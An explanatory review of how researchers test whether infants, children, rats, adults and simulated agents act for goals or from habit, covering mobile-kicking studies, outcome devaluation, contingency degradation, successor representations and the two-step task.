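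Like the model-free learner that pulled the cloth, the babybot cannot predict the effects of its movements. Yet its connected limb becomes more active than the others, over much the same time as an infant's. It should also pass the replay test, because a replayed effect follows movements of all four limbs equally often and so favours none of them. The replay therefore rules out excitement and coincidence, but not habit. Zaadnoordijk and her colleagues showed that more kicking, even with the connected leg, is not enough to distinguish an infant from a babybot, though they did not show that infants learn as the babybot does.

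### When the mobile stops responding

The babybot did not produce an extinction burst, a brief further increase in movement after the ribbon comes off. Its movements died down without the mobile to reinforce them. An infant who expects the mobile to respond might instead try harder for a while before giving up.

Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius, in *From Movement to Action*, report a follow-up experiment designed around this difference. They fitted 65 infants between 3 and 4.5 months old with movement sensors on all four limbs and a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). The infants saw a still picture of a mobile for two minutes. For the next three and a half minutes, moving one arm made the picture wiggle and played a sound. Then the picture was still again for two minutes.

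The researchers looked for an extinction burst and for a mismatch negativity, a dip in the EEG that can follow an event that violates an expectation. They compared the infant's brain responses just after movements of the trigger arm at the beginning and end of the experiment. The picture stayed still both times, so any difference should come from what the infant had learned to expect in between.

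The infants moved more and more while their arm controlled the picture, as in earlier studies. As a group, however, they showed neither sign of a violated expectation. The 36 infants who completed the middle phase showed no significant burst, and the 22 with enough usable EEG showed no significant mismatch negativity. Infants switch from a positive to a negative brain response to mismatches somewhere between two and six months, so averaging the two could hide both. The researchers therefore split the 22 infants by the direction of their response. Those with the negative response had moved the trigger arm more than the other arm while it controlled the picture. After the effect stopped, the burst in that arm relative to the other was also more pronounced in these infants than in those with the positive response.

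Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius conclude that only some infants of this age had built a causal model of their action and its effect. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Random variation alone would put some infants on each side of the split, and the comparison includes only 22 infants, however many measurements each provided. But if the split reflected only noise in the EEG, there would be no reason to expect the two groups to move differently. The groups did not differ significantly in how steeply their movement rose while the arm worked, which fits the lesson from the babybot that this rise is a poor guide to what an infant has learned.

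*From Movement to Action* rightly requires a burst of movement in the arm that had been moving the picture. An infant annoyed that the picture has stopped may thrash all four limbs without any idea that its own arm had been moving it. In another experiment, Meyer and Hunnius compared three-month-olds' brain responses to events the infants produced and to irregular events from outside, and found a difference. *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* cites this as a sign that infants may detect causal links between their actions and changes around them. But an infant that has just moved can also anticipate the timing of an event better, which might account for part of the difference.

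Later work has not made extinction bursts look more reliable. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026) gave 30 infants aged five to six months a plush monkey that repeated every sound they made. The infants vocalized more and more over three minutes. When the experimenter secretly switched the monkey off, their vocalizations seemed to rise and then fall, but the pattern was not statistically significant. The researchers excluded another 25 infants, 24 of them because they became upset and the session ended early. If some became upset because the monkey stopped responding, the study may have excluded the infants most likely to show a burst. It also had no control group with a monkey that made sounds at random, so part of the increase before the monkey was switched off may just be infants getting used to the toy.

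### Reading agency from movement and pauses

In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) look for the moment when an infant discovers that it controls the mobile. They tracked the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months. The mobile was still at first, then the experimenter made it turn, then the infant's foot made it turn through ribbons, and finally it was still again with the ribbons off. The ribbons tilted a bar, and a motor turned the mobile faster the more the bar tilted. The motor did not respond to tilts of less than one degree, so the bar's wobble after a kick could not turn the mobile alone.

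When the experimenter turned the mobile, the infants' foot movement fell by 34%. This is good evidence against the idea that a moving mobile simply excites babies into kicking. With the ribbons on, the feet covered 6.4 metres per minute in the first minute and 10.1 in each infant's most active minute. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because the most active of several minutes will exceed the first even if activity only varies at random. The infants could also have moved more as they got used to the mobile, since they had frozen when it first moved and may have relaxed later. A replay group would have controlled for this.

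The infants kept kicking at about 10.3 metres per minute after the ribbons came off, and Sloan and colleagues take this as a sign that the infants expected the mobile to respond and were trying to make it respond again. However, a model-free learner also continues for some time after its rewards stop. Infants also get fussier towards the end of a session, and the phase without ribbons always came last. Continued kicking is therefore weaker evidence than a further increase in movement of the limb that used to move the mobile.

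This study stands out for its analysis of coordination. The correlation between the speed of the connected foot and that of the mobile rose from 0.24 when the experimenter turned the mobile to 0.73 when the foot did. But it would have risen even for an infant who had noticed nothing, because the foot was driving the motor. The pauses are more interesting. Infants typically moved for about three seconds, froze when the mobile turned, and started again once it had stopped. Sloan and colleagues argue that the pauses are as informative as the kicks, because an infant who never stopped moving could not rule out that something else was turning the mobile.

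The pauses could provide this information, but an infant can pause without using it. The infants also froze when the experimenter turned the mobile. If they freeze whenever it moves, tying it to a foot will produce the same alternation of kicking and pausing, which looks like an experiment even if the infant learns nothing from it. A kick turns the mobile, the infant freezes, the mobile stops, and the infant kicks again.

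Sloan and colleagues built an "aha" detector to find the moment of discovery by locating the sharpest increase in each infant's rate of movement. One boy nearly doubled his rate about 95 seconds after the ribbons went on, while one girl was still speeding up gradually six minutes in. By the traditional standard both had detected the connection, but they count only a sudden jump as a sign of discovery. Sloan and Kelso mention in Scientific American's *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?* that one infant doubled her activity without showing any such sign. They agree with Zaadnoordijk's group that more kicking is not enough. But every record has a sharpest increase somewhere, so the test depends on the size of the jump. It would be useful to run the same detector on the babybot and compare the size of its jumps with the infants'.

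Sloan and colleagues interpret the jump as a phase transition, an abrupt change in a whole system, like water freezing. Here the system includes both infant and mobile. Kelso had already developed a mathematical model of this kind with the physicist Armin Fuchs. According to *Enactivism and Ecological Psychology*, its equations link the back-and-forth movements of the infant and the mobile, so that each affects the other. Spisak and colleagues point out that this model explains the change in behaviour without rewards, prediction or the detection of any connection. Kelso and Sloan see this as an account of how agency arises. But it also means that a sudden jump could occur in a system that predicts nothing, so the jump doesn't prove that the infant knows what its foot does.

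### Simulated infants that explore

More recently, researchers have used simulations to find out what an infant would need in order to behave as infants do. Spisak, Benad and colleagues, in *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants*, modelled a 1999 experiment by Philippe Rochat and Tricia Striano in which infants sucked on a pacifier that made a sound whenever they pressed it hard enough. In one condition the pitch followed the pressure, and in the other it was random. This is a good control because pressing produces sounds in both conditions, and only the relation between pressure and pitch differs. Two-month-olds more often pressed just hard enough to make a sound when the pitch followed the pressure. Newborns sucked the same way in both conditions.

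The modellers tried every combination of seven factors that might explain the difference in age, including strength, fatigue, noise in hearing or movement, and a preference for new sounds. They did this in two programs, one that learned by reducing its errors and one that learned from reward. In both, the factor that best matched the change was memory, meaning how many past sounds the program took into account. Agreement between two different methods makes memory a more credible explanation, but the correlation shows only what could have changed between birth and two months.

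Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues built their model of the mobile experiments around prediction, which the babybot lacks. The program keeps a table of how interesting it is to move each limb at each of ten levels of activity. At every step, it tries to produce the most interesting movement and predicts how the mobile will respond. If the prediction is wrong by more than a set margin, interest in that level of activity jumps to its maximum of 1, and if it is close enough, interest falls by 0.1. The program learns by reducing the sum of three average squared errors:

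(predicted response − actual response)² + (activity − most interesting activity)² + (activity − baseline activity)².

The researchers ran the program 20 times from different random starting points. As in infants, the connected limb became more active than the others, and overall activity was higher than with a replay. In one version, however, the replay group was unexpectedly more active for the first two minutes. Only some runs showed an extinction burst when the mobile stopped responding, which the researchers compare to the mixed findings in infants. When they reduced the program's 600 muscle commands to 50, some runs never came to favour the connected limb, so a tester who ran the program only once could have concluded either that it comes to favour that limb or that it doesn't.

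Spisak and colleagues count a mechanism as probably important if removing it stops their program from behaving like an infant. When they removed learning from prediction errors, the program no longer moved the connected limb more than the others, and they suggest that infants may need prediction too. But the babybot favours the connected limb without predicting anything, so the result shows only that this program needs prediction to do so. The occasional bursts are better support for prediction, because the babybot doesn't produce them.

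The program also shows a limit of extinction bursts as evidence. It has no rewards, and it moves its limbs to find out what will happen, not to make the mobile move. In Dolan and Dayan's terms, it has some knowledge of what its acts lead to but no desire for the outcome. A burst in the right arm would therefore be evidence that an infant had connected that arm with the mobile, but it would not show whether the infant moved the arm because it wanted the mobile to move.

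## Testing whether the action depends on the value of the goal

Outcome devaluation can test whether an agent acts because it wants the result. The tester trains an action that produces an outcome, makes the outcome worthless in a separate setting, and then lets the agent act again without delivering the outcome. If the action is a habit, the agent should keep performing it.

Psychologists developed the test on rats. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether they pressed or not. They then took the rats away from the lever and gave each one an aversion to one of the two foods. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) report in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* that the rats later pressed significantly less if their aversion was to the food they had earned by pressing than if it was to the other food. The rats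 received no food during this final test, so they must have remembered which food pressing used to produce.

### What each step rules out

A rat that has recently been ill may press less because it feels unwell or distrusts food in general. The free food controls for this. Every rat had developed an aversion to one of its foods, and the groups differed only in whether that food was the one they got by pressing or the free one.

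Researchers usually create the aversion by following the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They do this away from the lever, because otherwise the rat would learn that pressing leads to illness and would press less even if pressing were a pure habit. The rat also has to find out that it no longer likes the food. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which the animals experienced the devalued food before returning to the lever.

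Rats do not always work out for themselves what a food is now worth. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press for a food they had never eaten before. He then made some of them hungry and tested them without food. Hunger changed their pressing only if they had already eaten that food while hungry.

A numerical example shows why the food is withheld during the test. Suppose a press always produces a pellet worth 1, and a model-free agent updates its stored value for pressing as in the cloth example, but with a learning rate of 0.1. Starting from 0, the value after *n* presses is 1 − 0.9^*n*, or about 0.96 after 30. If the pellets then become worthless in another cage, the stored value stays at 0.96, because the agent corrects an action's value only just after taking that action.

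Another agent uses the same rule to learn how likely a press is to produce a pellet, then multiplies this probability by the pellet's current value to it. After 30 presses, it values pressing at 0.96 × 1 = 0.96, the same as the model-free agent does. After devaluation, this value falls to 0.96 × 0 = 0 before the agent presses again.

| Point in the experiment | Stored value of pressing | Probability of a pellet × its present value |
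|---|---|---|
| End of training | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Start of the test, pellets worthless | 0.96 | 0 |
| After ten presses without pellets, pellets still wanted | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After ten presses without pellets, pellets worthless | 0.33 | 0 |
| After ten presses with pellets, pellets still wanted | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| After ten presses with pellets, pellets worthless | 0.33 | 0 |

If the tester delivered pellets during the test, a model-free agent's stored value would drop to 0.33 if it no longer wanted them and rise to 0.99 if it did. The agent would then seem to pass, when it had only learned from the test. Without pellets, its stored value falls at the same rate in both cases, so any difference between the groups has to come from what they learned before the test. The difference should be clearest at the start, before repeated failure makes both groups act less.

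When experimenters withhold the outcome, the agent may notice and give up. This happened in an earlier study by Klossek and Dickinson, in which children had learned that a single touch on a screen always started a cartoon. When the cartoons stopped coming, many children stopped touching almost instantly. For the 2011 study, Klossek and colleagues varied the number of touches needed between one and five, so that unrewarded touches were normal.

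Long training can make rats fail the test. In 1982, Adams gave one group of rats 100 rewarded presses and another group 500. Only the group with 100 pressed less after devaluation. The worked example cannot explain this difference, because its stored value is practically 1 after either amount of training, so both groups would fail. The rats with less training must have used something else, presumably what they knew about the food, and the rats with more training had stopped using it or used it less.

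The overtrained animals probably still knew what the lever was for. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) describes studies in which researchers disrupted the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control habits, and the animals' actions remained sensitive to devaluation. If overtraining erased knowledge of the outcome, it is hard to see why disrupting a region that helps control habits would preserve that sensitivity.

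### Desire and belief

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that a test of this kind could settle when to explain an animal's action by its intentions. Replying to two critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they restate that the animal must desire the outcome and believe that the action brings it about. Dolan and Dayan require the same, but Heyes and Dickinson also ask for experimental evidence that the desire and the belief combine rationally. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls the two requirements the desire criterion and the belief criterion. Devaluation tests the desire criterion, while the belief criterion requires the effect of devaluation to depend on the relation between the action and the outcome.

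The belief criterion is needed because some behaviour depends on the value of a reward without being a way of getting it. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signals food. It pecked at the stimulus, as pigeons do, although pecking did not produce the food. The experimenters then made each peck cancel the food. The pigeon stopped pecking and the food returned, which made the stimulus attractive again, so the pigeon resumed pecking and lost the food. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A bird that pecked because it believed pecking produced food would have had good reason to stop permanently.

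Automatic approach of this kind can still pass a devaluation test. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* treats rats' nose-poking as an example and reports that they did it less after the reward lost its value. In the same study, lever-pressing by rats given the drug MK-801 still depended on the value of the outcome, but seemed to depend less on whether pressing produced it. A devaluation test alone would have classified these rats as goal-directed.

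A related problem arises when there is only one lever. Seeing it may remind the rat of the food, and a rat that now dislikes the food may be less drawn to the lever. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* builds something like this into a model of the rat's brain. Seeing the lever activates a representation of the food, more strongly if the simulated rat is hungry than if it is full, and this affects how likely it is to press. The paper classes this behavior as goal-directed because the lever does not trigger the press directly. But the process starts from the lever, and the rat need not first consider what a press would achieve.

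A task for adults in *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* largely avoids this problem. Participants use a joystick to tilt a picture of a vending machine to the left for one product and to the right for another. The experimenter then tells them that one product has lost some of its value. Since both actions involve the same machine, seeing it gives them no reason to prefer one direction. Before the test, participants must correctly answer six questions in a row about which tilt gives which product, so a person who fails the test probably did learn what each action does.

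Testers should also check that the outcome actually lost its value. In *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT)*, 58 adults rated how pleasant they found each outcome before and after devaluation. The average rating of the devalued outcome fell from 3.5 to 2.1, while the other stayed at 3.9. Devaluation clearly affected responding, but participants still made about three-quarters as many responses for the devalued outcome (261) as for the other (354). Some of the responses for the devalued outcome may have been habitual. Others may have come from people who still quite liked it, since its average rating had fallen by less than half.

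### Cartoons that children have seen too often

Young children cannot follow instructions about changing values, and experimenters cannot make them sick with lithium chloride. In 2008, Klossek, Russell and Dickinson instead used boredom to lower the value of a goal. Children learned to move two icons on a touch screen, each of which started clips from a different cartoon. The experimenters then showed them clips from one cartoon repeatedly, and finally let them use both icons with no clips playing.

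Jacquey and colleagues tested three groups of children, aged 16 to 27 months, 27 to 37 months and 37 to 48 months. All three groups learned the two actions and came to prefer the cartoon they had seen less of. In the final test, with nothing on the screen to prompt them, only the two older groups favoured the action that had produced the preferred cartoon. The youngest children did not combine their preference with what they had learned about the actions.

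The youngest children might have found it hard to keep two actions and two cartoons apart. Kenward, Folke and colleagues (2009), in *Goal directedness and decision making in infants*, tried a simpler version with children of 14, 19 and 24 months. The children learned only one action, pressing a button to get an object out of a box, and the experimenters raised the object's value instead of lowering it. A control group learned the same action, but the object's value was left unchanged. When the object had disappeared, the 24-month-olds who now valued it more were more likely than the controls to press the button. The 14- and 19-month-olds showed no such difference.

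Raising the goal's value tests the same thing as lowering it, because a stored value of 0.96 stays the same in either case. The two studies also roughly agree on the age at which children pass. The group that failed in 2008 spanned almost a year in age and included some children older than 24 months, so it may have contained some who would have passed individually. These results can't establish the age more precisely than about two years.

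Three-year-olds can also fail if they learn differently. In the 2011 study, Klossek and colleagues tested 42 children aged three and four. Half always saw two butterfly icons side by side and could choose between them, while the others saw the same butterflies one at a time. All the children earned about ten clips from each cartoon. They then watched three clips from one cartoon five times each, over roughly three and a half minutes, and had one minute with both butterflies and no clips.

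The children who had been able to choose now preferred the butterfly that went with the less familiar cartoon. The others showed no significant sensitivity to the change. Since both groups had experienced both cartoons as results of their own actions, the opportunity to choose seems to have made the difference. Kosaki and Dickinson had similarly found in earlier work that long training left rats sensitive to devaluation if they could choose between two levers, but not if they had only one. Having to choose may keep an agent's attention on what each action is for.

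The children who saw one butterfly at a time may have failed for another reason. They had pressed faster than the other group throughout training, and when they first saw both butterflies together in the test, they might have pressed both out of excitement or curiosity. Still, they were well past the age at which children can pass, and twenty trials is hardly overtraining. Their failure is a good reason not to treat the test as a measure of age. It also suggests that giving the younger children a single button did not simplify the task in every respect, although the 24-month-olds still passed.

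### Eight months or two years?

Willatts found that by about eight months, babies adjust how they pull a cloth to suit the toy on it. If Jacquey and colleagues are right that children only become truly capable of goal-directed action towards the end of their second year, these babies were not pulling the cloth to get the toy. But a baby can see the toy while pulling the cloth, whereas a child in a devaluation test has to recall an outcome that isn't there, remember that its value has changed, and use both facts to decide.

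Simple forgetting is unlikely to explain why 14- and 19-month-olds fail. According to the studies that Jacquey and colleagues review, three-month-olds remember how to work a mobile for about a week, and 18-month-olds remember similar tasks for about three months. However, these studies measure whether the infant repeats the action, which a habit would be enough to produce. A child could remember to press the button but forget which object came out.

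Kenward and colleagues consider three explanations for the younger children's results. The children may not have learned what came out, they may not have come to want the object more, or they may have had both the knowledge and the desire without combining them. Jacquey and colleagues report that the change in value worked at every age. If this is true, the main remaining explanations are that the younger children did not learn what came out or did not combine that knowledge with their desire.

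An experiment with eye movements favours the failure-to-combine explanation, at least in younger infants. The infants learned that looking to each side produced a different sound. When the experimenters later played one of the sounds, 12-month-olds tended to look to the side that had produced it. Seven-month-olds did not, but their pupils widened when they looked to the wrong side, which suggests surprise. They seem to have known the connection but been unable to use it to choose where to look. A year later, they could plausibly use such knowledge while a sound was playing, but not yet without a reminder.

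Jacquey and colleagues also mention that inhibition, the ability to hold back an action, may develop alongside goal-directed choice. Poor inhibition could explain failures with the two cartoons, because a child who starts to press the familiar icon has to stop. It is a less convincing explanation for failures with the button and the box, where the object had become more valuable and the child only had to press more than it would have otherwise.

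The results at two years show that toddlers begin to act for absent outcomes at about that age. This is a more demanding form of goal-directed action, so the results do not show that an eight-month-old's pull is a habit. A fairer test for the younger baby would keep the toys in view. The tester could let the baby play with one toy until it was bored, then put that toy on one cloth and an equally familiar toy on another. If the baby still pulled both cloths equally, a failure of memory would be unlikely to be the explanation. If it pulled only the cloth with the more interesting toy, the tester would know that the toy's value mattered, but not whether the baby had thought about getting the toy or had merely been attracted to that side.

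Looking toward an outcome before it arrives is only limited evidence that an agent acted to produce it. Six- and eight-month-olds who have learned that looking at a red disk makes a picture appear start looking where the picture will be before it appears. Jacquey and colleagues describe a simulated infant that does the same without having the goal of making the picture appear. It learns by reinforcement that looking there after looking at the disk is rewarded.

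### Adults who do not form habits on demand

A failed devaluation test would be good evidence of habit if researchers could reliably produce habits and show that failure on the test follows. They often can with rats. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that long training made human adults less sensitive to devaluation, as it had Adams's rats. But in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to induce habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* adds that de Wit's group and others could not replicate the 2009 result.

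This affects how to interpret a single person's failure. Suppose training gives half the participants a habit, that all of these fail the test, and that a fifth of the others fail because they misunderstood or weren't paying attention. Habit then causes about 83% of the failures. If the training gives only one participant in ten a habit, the figure drops to about 36% on the same test. Nobody knows the true proportions, but researchers have repeatedly failed to induce habits, which makes the lower figure more plausible for short laboratory tasks. Long training alone does not justify attributing a failure to habit.

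The laboratory setting may be part of the problem, because an adult who presses keys for an experimenter expects something to change and watches for it. The study with the free-operant framework therefore moved training to an app that people used over several days to collect gold. On the third or tenth day, depending on the group, a message announced that the warehouse was full and could store no more gold until the next day. Participants had to type a three-letter code so that they could not miss the message. On the day before and the day after, they saw a similar message saying that the warehouse was only half full. The researchers counted how often people kept opening the app, and report that they induced habits with longer training.

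*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a quicker method that produced inflexible responding in about an hour. But the researchers had to exclude around half the participants in one experiment. A change to the game reduced exclusions to around 30%, but made the effect of overtraining slightly less reliable. The researchers have not yet checked whether people who respond inflexibly in the game also do so in other habit tests or in daily life.

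Failed tests can still be informative. Heyes and Dickinson accept that an animal may fail because the experimenter changed the wrong thing. For example, when rats are thirsty instead of hungry, their pressing changes only if they have already had the sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this could mistake unchanged pressing for habit. But Heyes and Dickinson also object to protecting intentional explanations from every unfavourable result. If confusion could explain any failure, no behaviour could count against intention. The sensible response is to check for confusion separately, as the vending-machine task does with its questions, and to take a failure more seriously when the agent passes those checks.

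### Devaluation with frozen weights

An artificial agent cannot get bored or suspicious, and the tester can train it for as long as necessary. Suppose a program has learned to pull a cloth to get a red block and a string to get a blue one, with a reward of 1 for each block. The tester freezes the program's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, then changes the reward for the red block to 0 and checks whether the program still pulls the cloth.

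If nothing a frozen program observes has changed, it will pull the cloth exactly as often after the goal loses its value as before, because its policy depends only on what it observes. This is true however much training it had and whatever its network represents. In most set-ups, the reward is used only to adjust the weights during training, and the policy does not observe it. The program is therefore in the same position as a rat that has not tasted the food since it became worthless. Its failure on the test follows from the set-up, and it would be a mistake to report it as a discovery about the program's goals.

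The test is informative only if the program can find out what a block is worth. The tester could add two lights to the training environment, one for each block. Each light would be on when its block is worth 1 and off when it is worth 0. But a model-free learner that practises pulling the cloth with the red light both on and off can store a separate value for pulling in each case. It will then leave the cloth alone out of habit when the light is off.

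The tester can avoid this by keeping the two lessons apart. In one room, the program learns to use the cloth and the string with both lights always on. In another, the blocks lie within reach and the lights vary, so the program learns to take a block only when its light is on. In the test, it faces the cloth and the string with the red light off for the first time. A program that combines what it learned in the two rooms should leave the cloth alone and still pull the string. If it stops pulling both, it may have learned only to do nothing when a light is off. The tester should also repeat the test with the blue light off instead, in case the program prefers strings.

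If the weights are frozen, the tester has little reason to withhold the outcome. However, some networks carry information from one step to the next and can adapt within an episode even with frozen weights. If such a program becomes less likely to pull after getting a worthless block, it may have learned this during the test. The safest measure is the first pull, and the tester can often read its probability directly from the network instead of estimating it from many trials.

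Researchers have used devaluation tests on simulated agents, though mainly to explain animal behaviour. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, an agent earned a reward of 1 only by pressing a lever and entering a food tray, in that order. After a moderate or a large amount of training, the modellers changed the value of the food to −1, as if they had paired it with poison, then tested whether the agent would reproduce the effect of overtraining in Adams's rats. They knew what the agent's habitual and goal-directed processes were each doing because they had built both. With a network trained only to earn reward, the tester has to infer this from behaviour.

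A program can pass a devaluation test without planning. It could store a prediction of which states will follow, called a successor representation, and multiply this by the current rewards. Mugan and colleagues note that such an agent adjusts quickly to a simple devaluation but slowly when its actions begin to have different consequences. A language-model agent can learn the new value from a sentence, but it may also have read how a goal-directed agent is supposed to respond.

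## Testing whether the action depends on its link to the goal

Devaluation changes the value of a goal but not how to reach it. The opposite test keeps the goal as attractive as before but changes whether the action brings it about. For example, an adult might hand over the toy whether or not the child pulls the cloth.

Suppose a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.5 in any second in which it presses a lever, and never gets one otherwise. Psychologists measure the link between the press and the pellet as a difference:

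difference = P(pellet, given a press) − P(pellet, given no press).

Here the difference is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. In contingency degradation, the experimenter adds free pellets, also with probability 0.5, in the seconds when the rat does not press. Pressing still produces a pellet as often as before, but the difference is now 0, so the rat would get just as much food without pressing. Omission training goes further and gives the pellet only when the rat does *not* press. The pigeon whose pecks cancelled its food was under the same kind of arrangement.

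| Arrangement | Chance of a pellet with a press | Chance of a pellet without a press | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Contingency degradation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Omission training | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Extinction (no more pellets) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extinction also brings the difference to 0, but then the rat may stop pressing just because the food has gone. During degradation there is at least as much food as before, but the rat may press less because it is full. A control group should therefore get the same number of free pellets in another flavour. These fill the animals equally, but pressing the lever remains the only way to get the flavour it delivers.

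### Relearning that looks like sensitivity

Even a model-free agent eventually presses less when pellets are free. Suppose it starts with stored values of 0.5 for pressing and 0 for waiting, and a learning rate of 0.1. Free pellets do not change the value of pressing, because a press still yields the same reward. But each wait now yields 0.5 on average, so after *n* waits the stored value of waiting averages 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*), which is 0.05 after one wait, 0.33 after ten and 0.48 after thirty. By then the agent has little reason to prefer pressing. A tester who compared its pressing before and after a week of free pellets would wrongly conclude that it understood the change.

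A planning agent does no better on this test. If it uses the same rule to estimate the chance of a pellet after a wait, then multiplies that chance by the pellet's value of 1, it gets the same numbers. Every wait that could teach a planner that waiting produces a pellet also raises the stored value of waiting, so how fast pressing declines can't distinguish the two agents. The same is true of omission training, where the stored value of pressing also falls.

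According to *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, animals with extensive training respond less, or later, to contingency degradation, and damage to the dorsolateral striatum partly reduces this effect of training. The usual explanation is that a habit has taken over, but a well-practised rat may also press so constantly that it rarely waits long enough to discover the free pellets. To check this, the tester can compare animals after the same number of free pellets instead of the same number of sessions.

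To exclude slow relearning, the tester has to separate learning from testing, as in devaluation. An adult could hand a child the toy every minute or so while the cloth is out of reach. The tester would then bring the cloth back and score only the child's first opportunity to pull. The stored value of waiting beside a reachable cloth would not have changed, so a child acting on stored values should pull as promptly as before. A child who expects more free toys can wait. However, a child who pulls anyway may have reasonably concluded that adults help only when the cloth is out of reach. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by using a longer route to the goal and changing a link near its end, so that the agent can learn about the change without returning to the choice that the tester will score.

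### Stored predictions of what comes next

A building has six rooms, and an agent chooses whether to start in room 1 or room 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which gives a reward of 10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which gives a reward of 1.

An agent could learn this building by storing a successor representation, which Carvalho and colleagues define as a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state from each starting state, with later visits counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the entries for a start in room 1 are 1 for room 3 and 0.9 for room 5. To value that start, the agent multiplies each entry by that room's reward and adds the results, which gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. A start in room 2 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent starts in room 1.

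Now the experimenter swaps the rewards and lets the agent find out by starting it in rooms 3 and 4. The agent learns that the reward is now 1 in room 5 and 10 in room 6. Its predictions about where each start leads are still correct, so multiplying them by the new rewards gives 0.9 for room 1 and 9 for room 2. It correctly chooses room 2 without having returned to either room 1 or room 2.

Suppose the experimenter instead changes the doors but not the rewards, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. The agent again experiences only the later rooms. It should now start in room 2, but it chooses room 1 because it still predicts that room 1 leads to room 5 and the reward of 10. It corrects its predictions for a room only after leaving that room. With a learning rate of 0.5, one trip from each start would make the two values equal at 4.95, and a second trip would make room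 2's value higher.

| Change | Stored values of actions | Stored predictions of states | Planning from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 against 0.9: room 1, right | 9 against 0.9: room 1, right | 9 against 0.9: room 1, right |
| Rewards swapped | 9 against 0.9: room 1, wrong | 0.9 against 9: room 2, right | 0.9 against 9: room 2, right |
| Doors changed | 9 against 0.9: room 1, wrong | 9 against 0.9: room 1, wrong | 0.9 against 9: room 2, right |

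*(Each cell compares the value of starting in room 1 with that of starting in room 2.)*

This way of learning takes little computation and suits an environment where the routes are stable and the goals keep changing. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that choices which look model-based can come from the same kind of error correction as model-free learning, applied to a different description of the agent's situation. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers long took success after either kind of change as a sign of model-based learning. However, only the changed doors require the agent to put the steps together in a new way.

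### People given both changes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, ran almost exactly this comparison. In their first study, 58 people each played twenty games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward, and then rated which starting picture they preferred. In the next phase, every sequence began at the second picture. In some games the rewards had changed places, in others the final pictures had changed places, and in the rest nothing had changed. The participants then rated the starting pictures again, without having seen a full sequence since the change.

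People changed their preference most when the rewards had moved, less when the pictures had moved, and far less when nothing had moved. Stored action values can't explain this, because an agent relying on them would not have adjusted to either change. A pure planner would have adjusted equally to both, and an agent using only a successor representation would not have adjusted when the pictures moved. Momennejad and colleagues conclude that people combine stored predictions with some planning. Participants also took longer to answer after the pictures had moved, which fits the idea that this change made them do more of the computation when they answered.

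A planner that learned about rewards faster than about sequences would produce the same pattern. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In the first study, however, people took about as long to learn one change as the other, which counts against this explanation. In the second study, participants chose their way through the rooms of a castle and again adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes.

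The study by Momennejad and colleagues also included what they call policy revaluation, a useful control for difficulty. Suppose room 4 also has a door to room 7, which has no reward, so the agent always takes the door to room 6. The experimenter then raises the reward in room 7 to 20 and lets the agent discover this from room 4. As in the simple swap, only an amount has changed. But the stored prediction for room 2 is based on the agent going on to room 6, so an agent relying on it will still start in room 1. If people did worse here than after a simple swap, it could not be because routes are harder to learn than amounts.

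The conclusion that people mix two methods rests on group averages. If some people only planned and others relied only on stored predictions, the group's average would also fall between the two predicted results. Participants also got better at adjusting over the twenty games. Some may have realized that a change always came in the middle of a game and learned how to respond.

### The two-step task

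The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, is used to detect planning from a long run of ordinary choices instead of from one test. The participant first chooses A or B. Choice A usually leads to state *a* and choice B to state *b*, but on 30% of trials each leads to the other state. The participant then makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participant has to keep learning.

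The rare transitions make the task informative. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in *b* by a rare transition and gets a reward there. If they rely on stored values, they will be more likely to choose A again, since a reward followed it. If they plan, they will be more likely to switch to B, because B usually leads to *b*. The sign of planning is therefore that the effect of a reward on the next choice depends on whether the transition was common or rare.

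| After choosing A | Stored values of A and B | Planning | Fixed response to the last outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition to *a*, reward | Repeat A | Repeat A | Choose A |
| Rare transition to *b*, reward | Repeat A | Switch to B | Choose B |
| Common transition to *a*, no reward | Switch to B | Switch to B | Choose B |
| Rare transition to *b*, no reward | Switch to B | Repeat A | Choose A |

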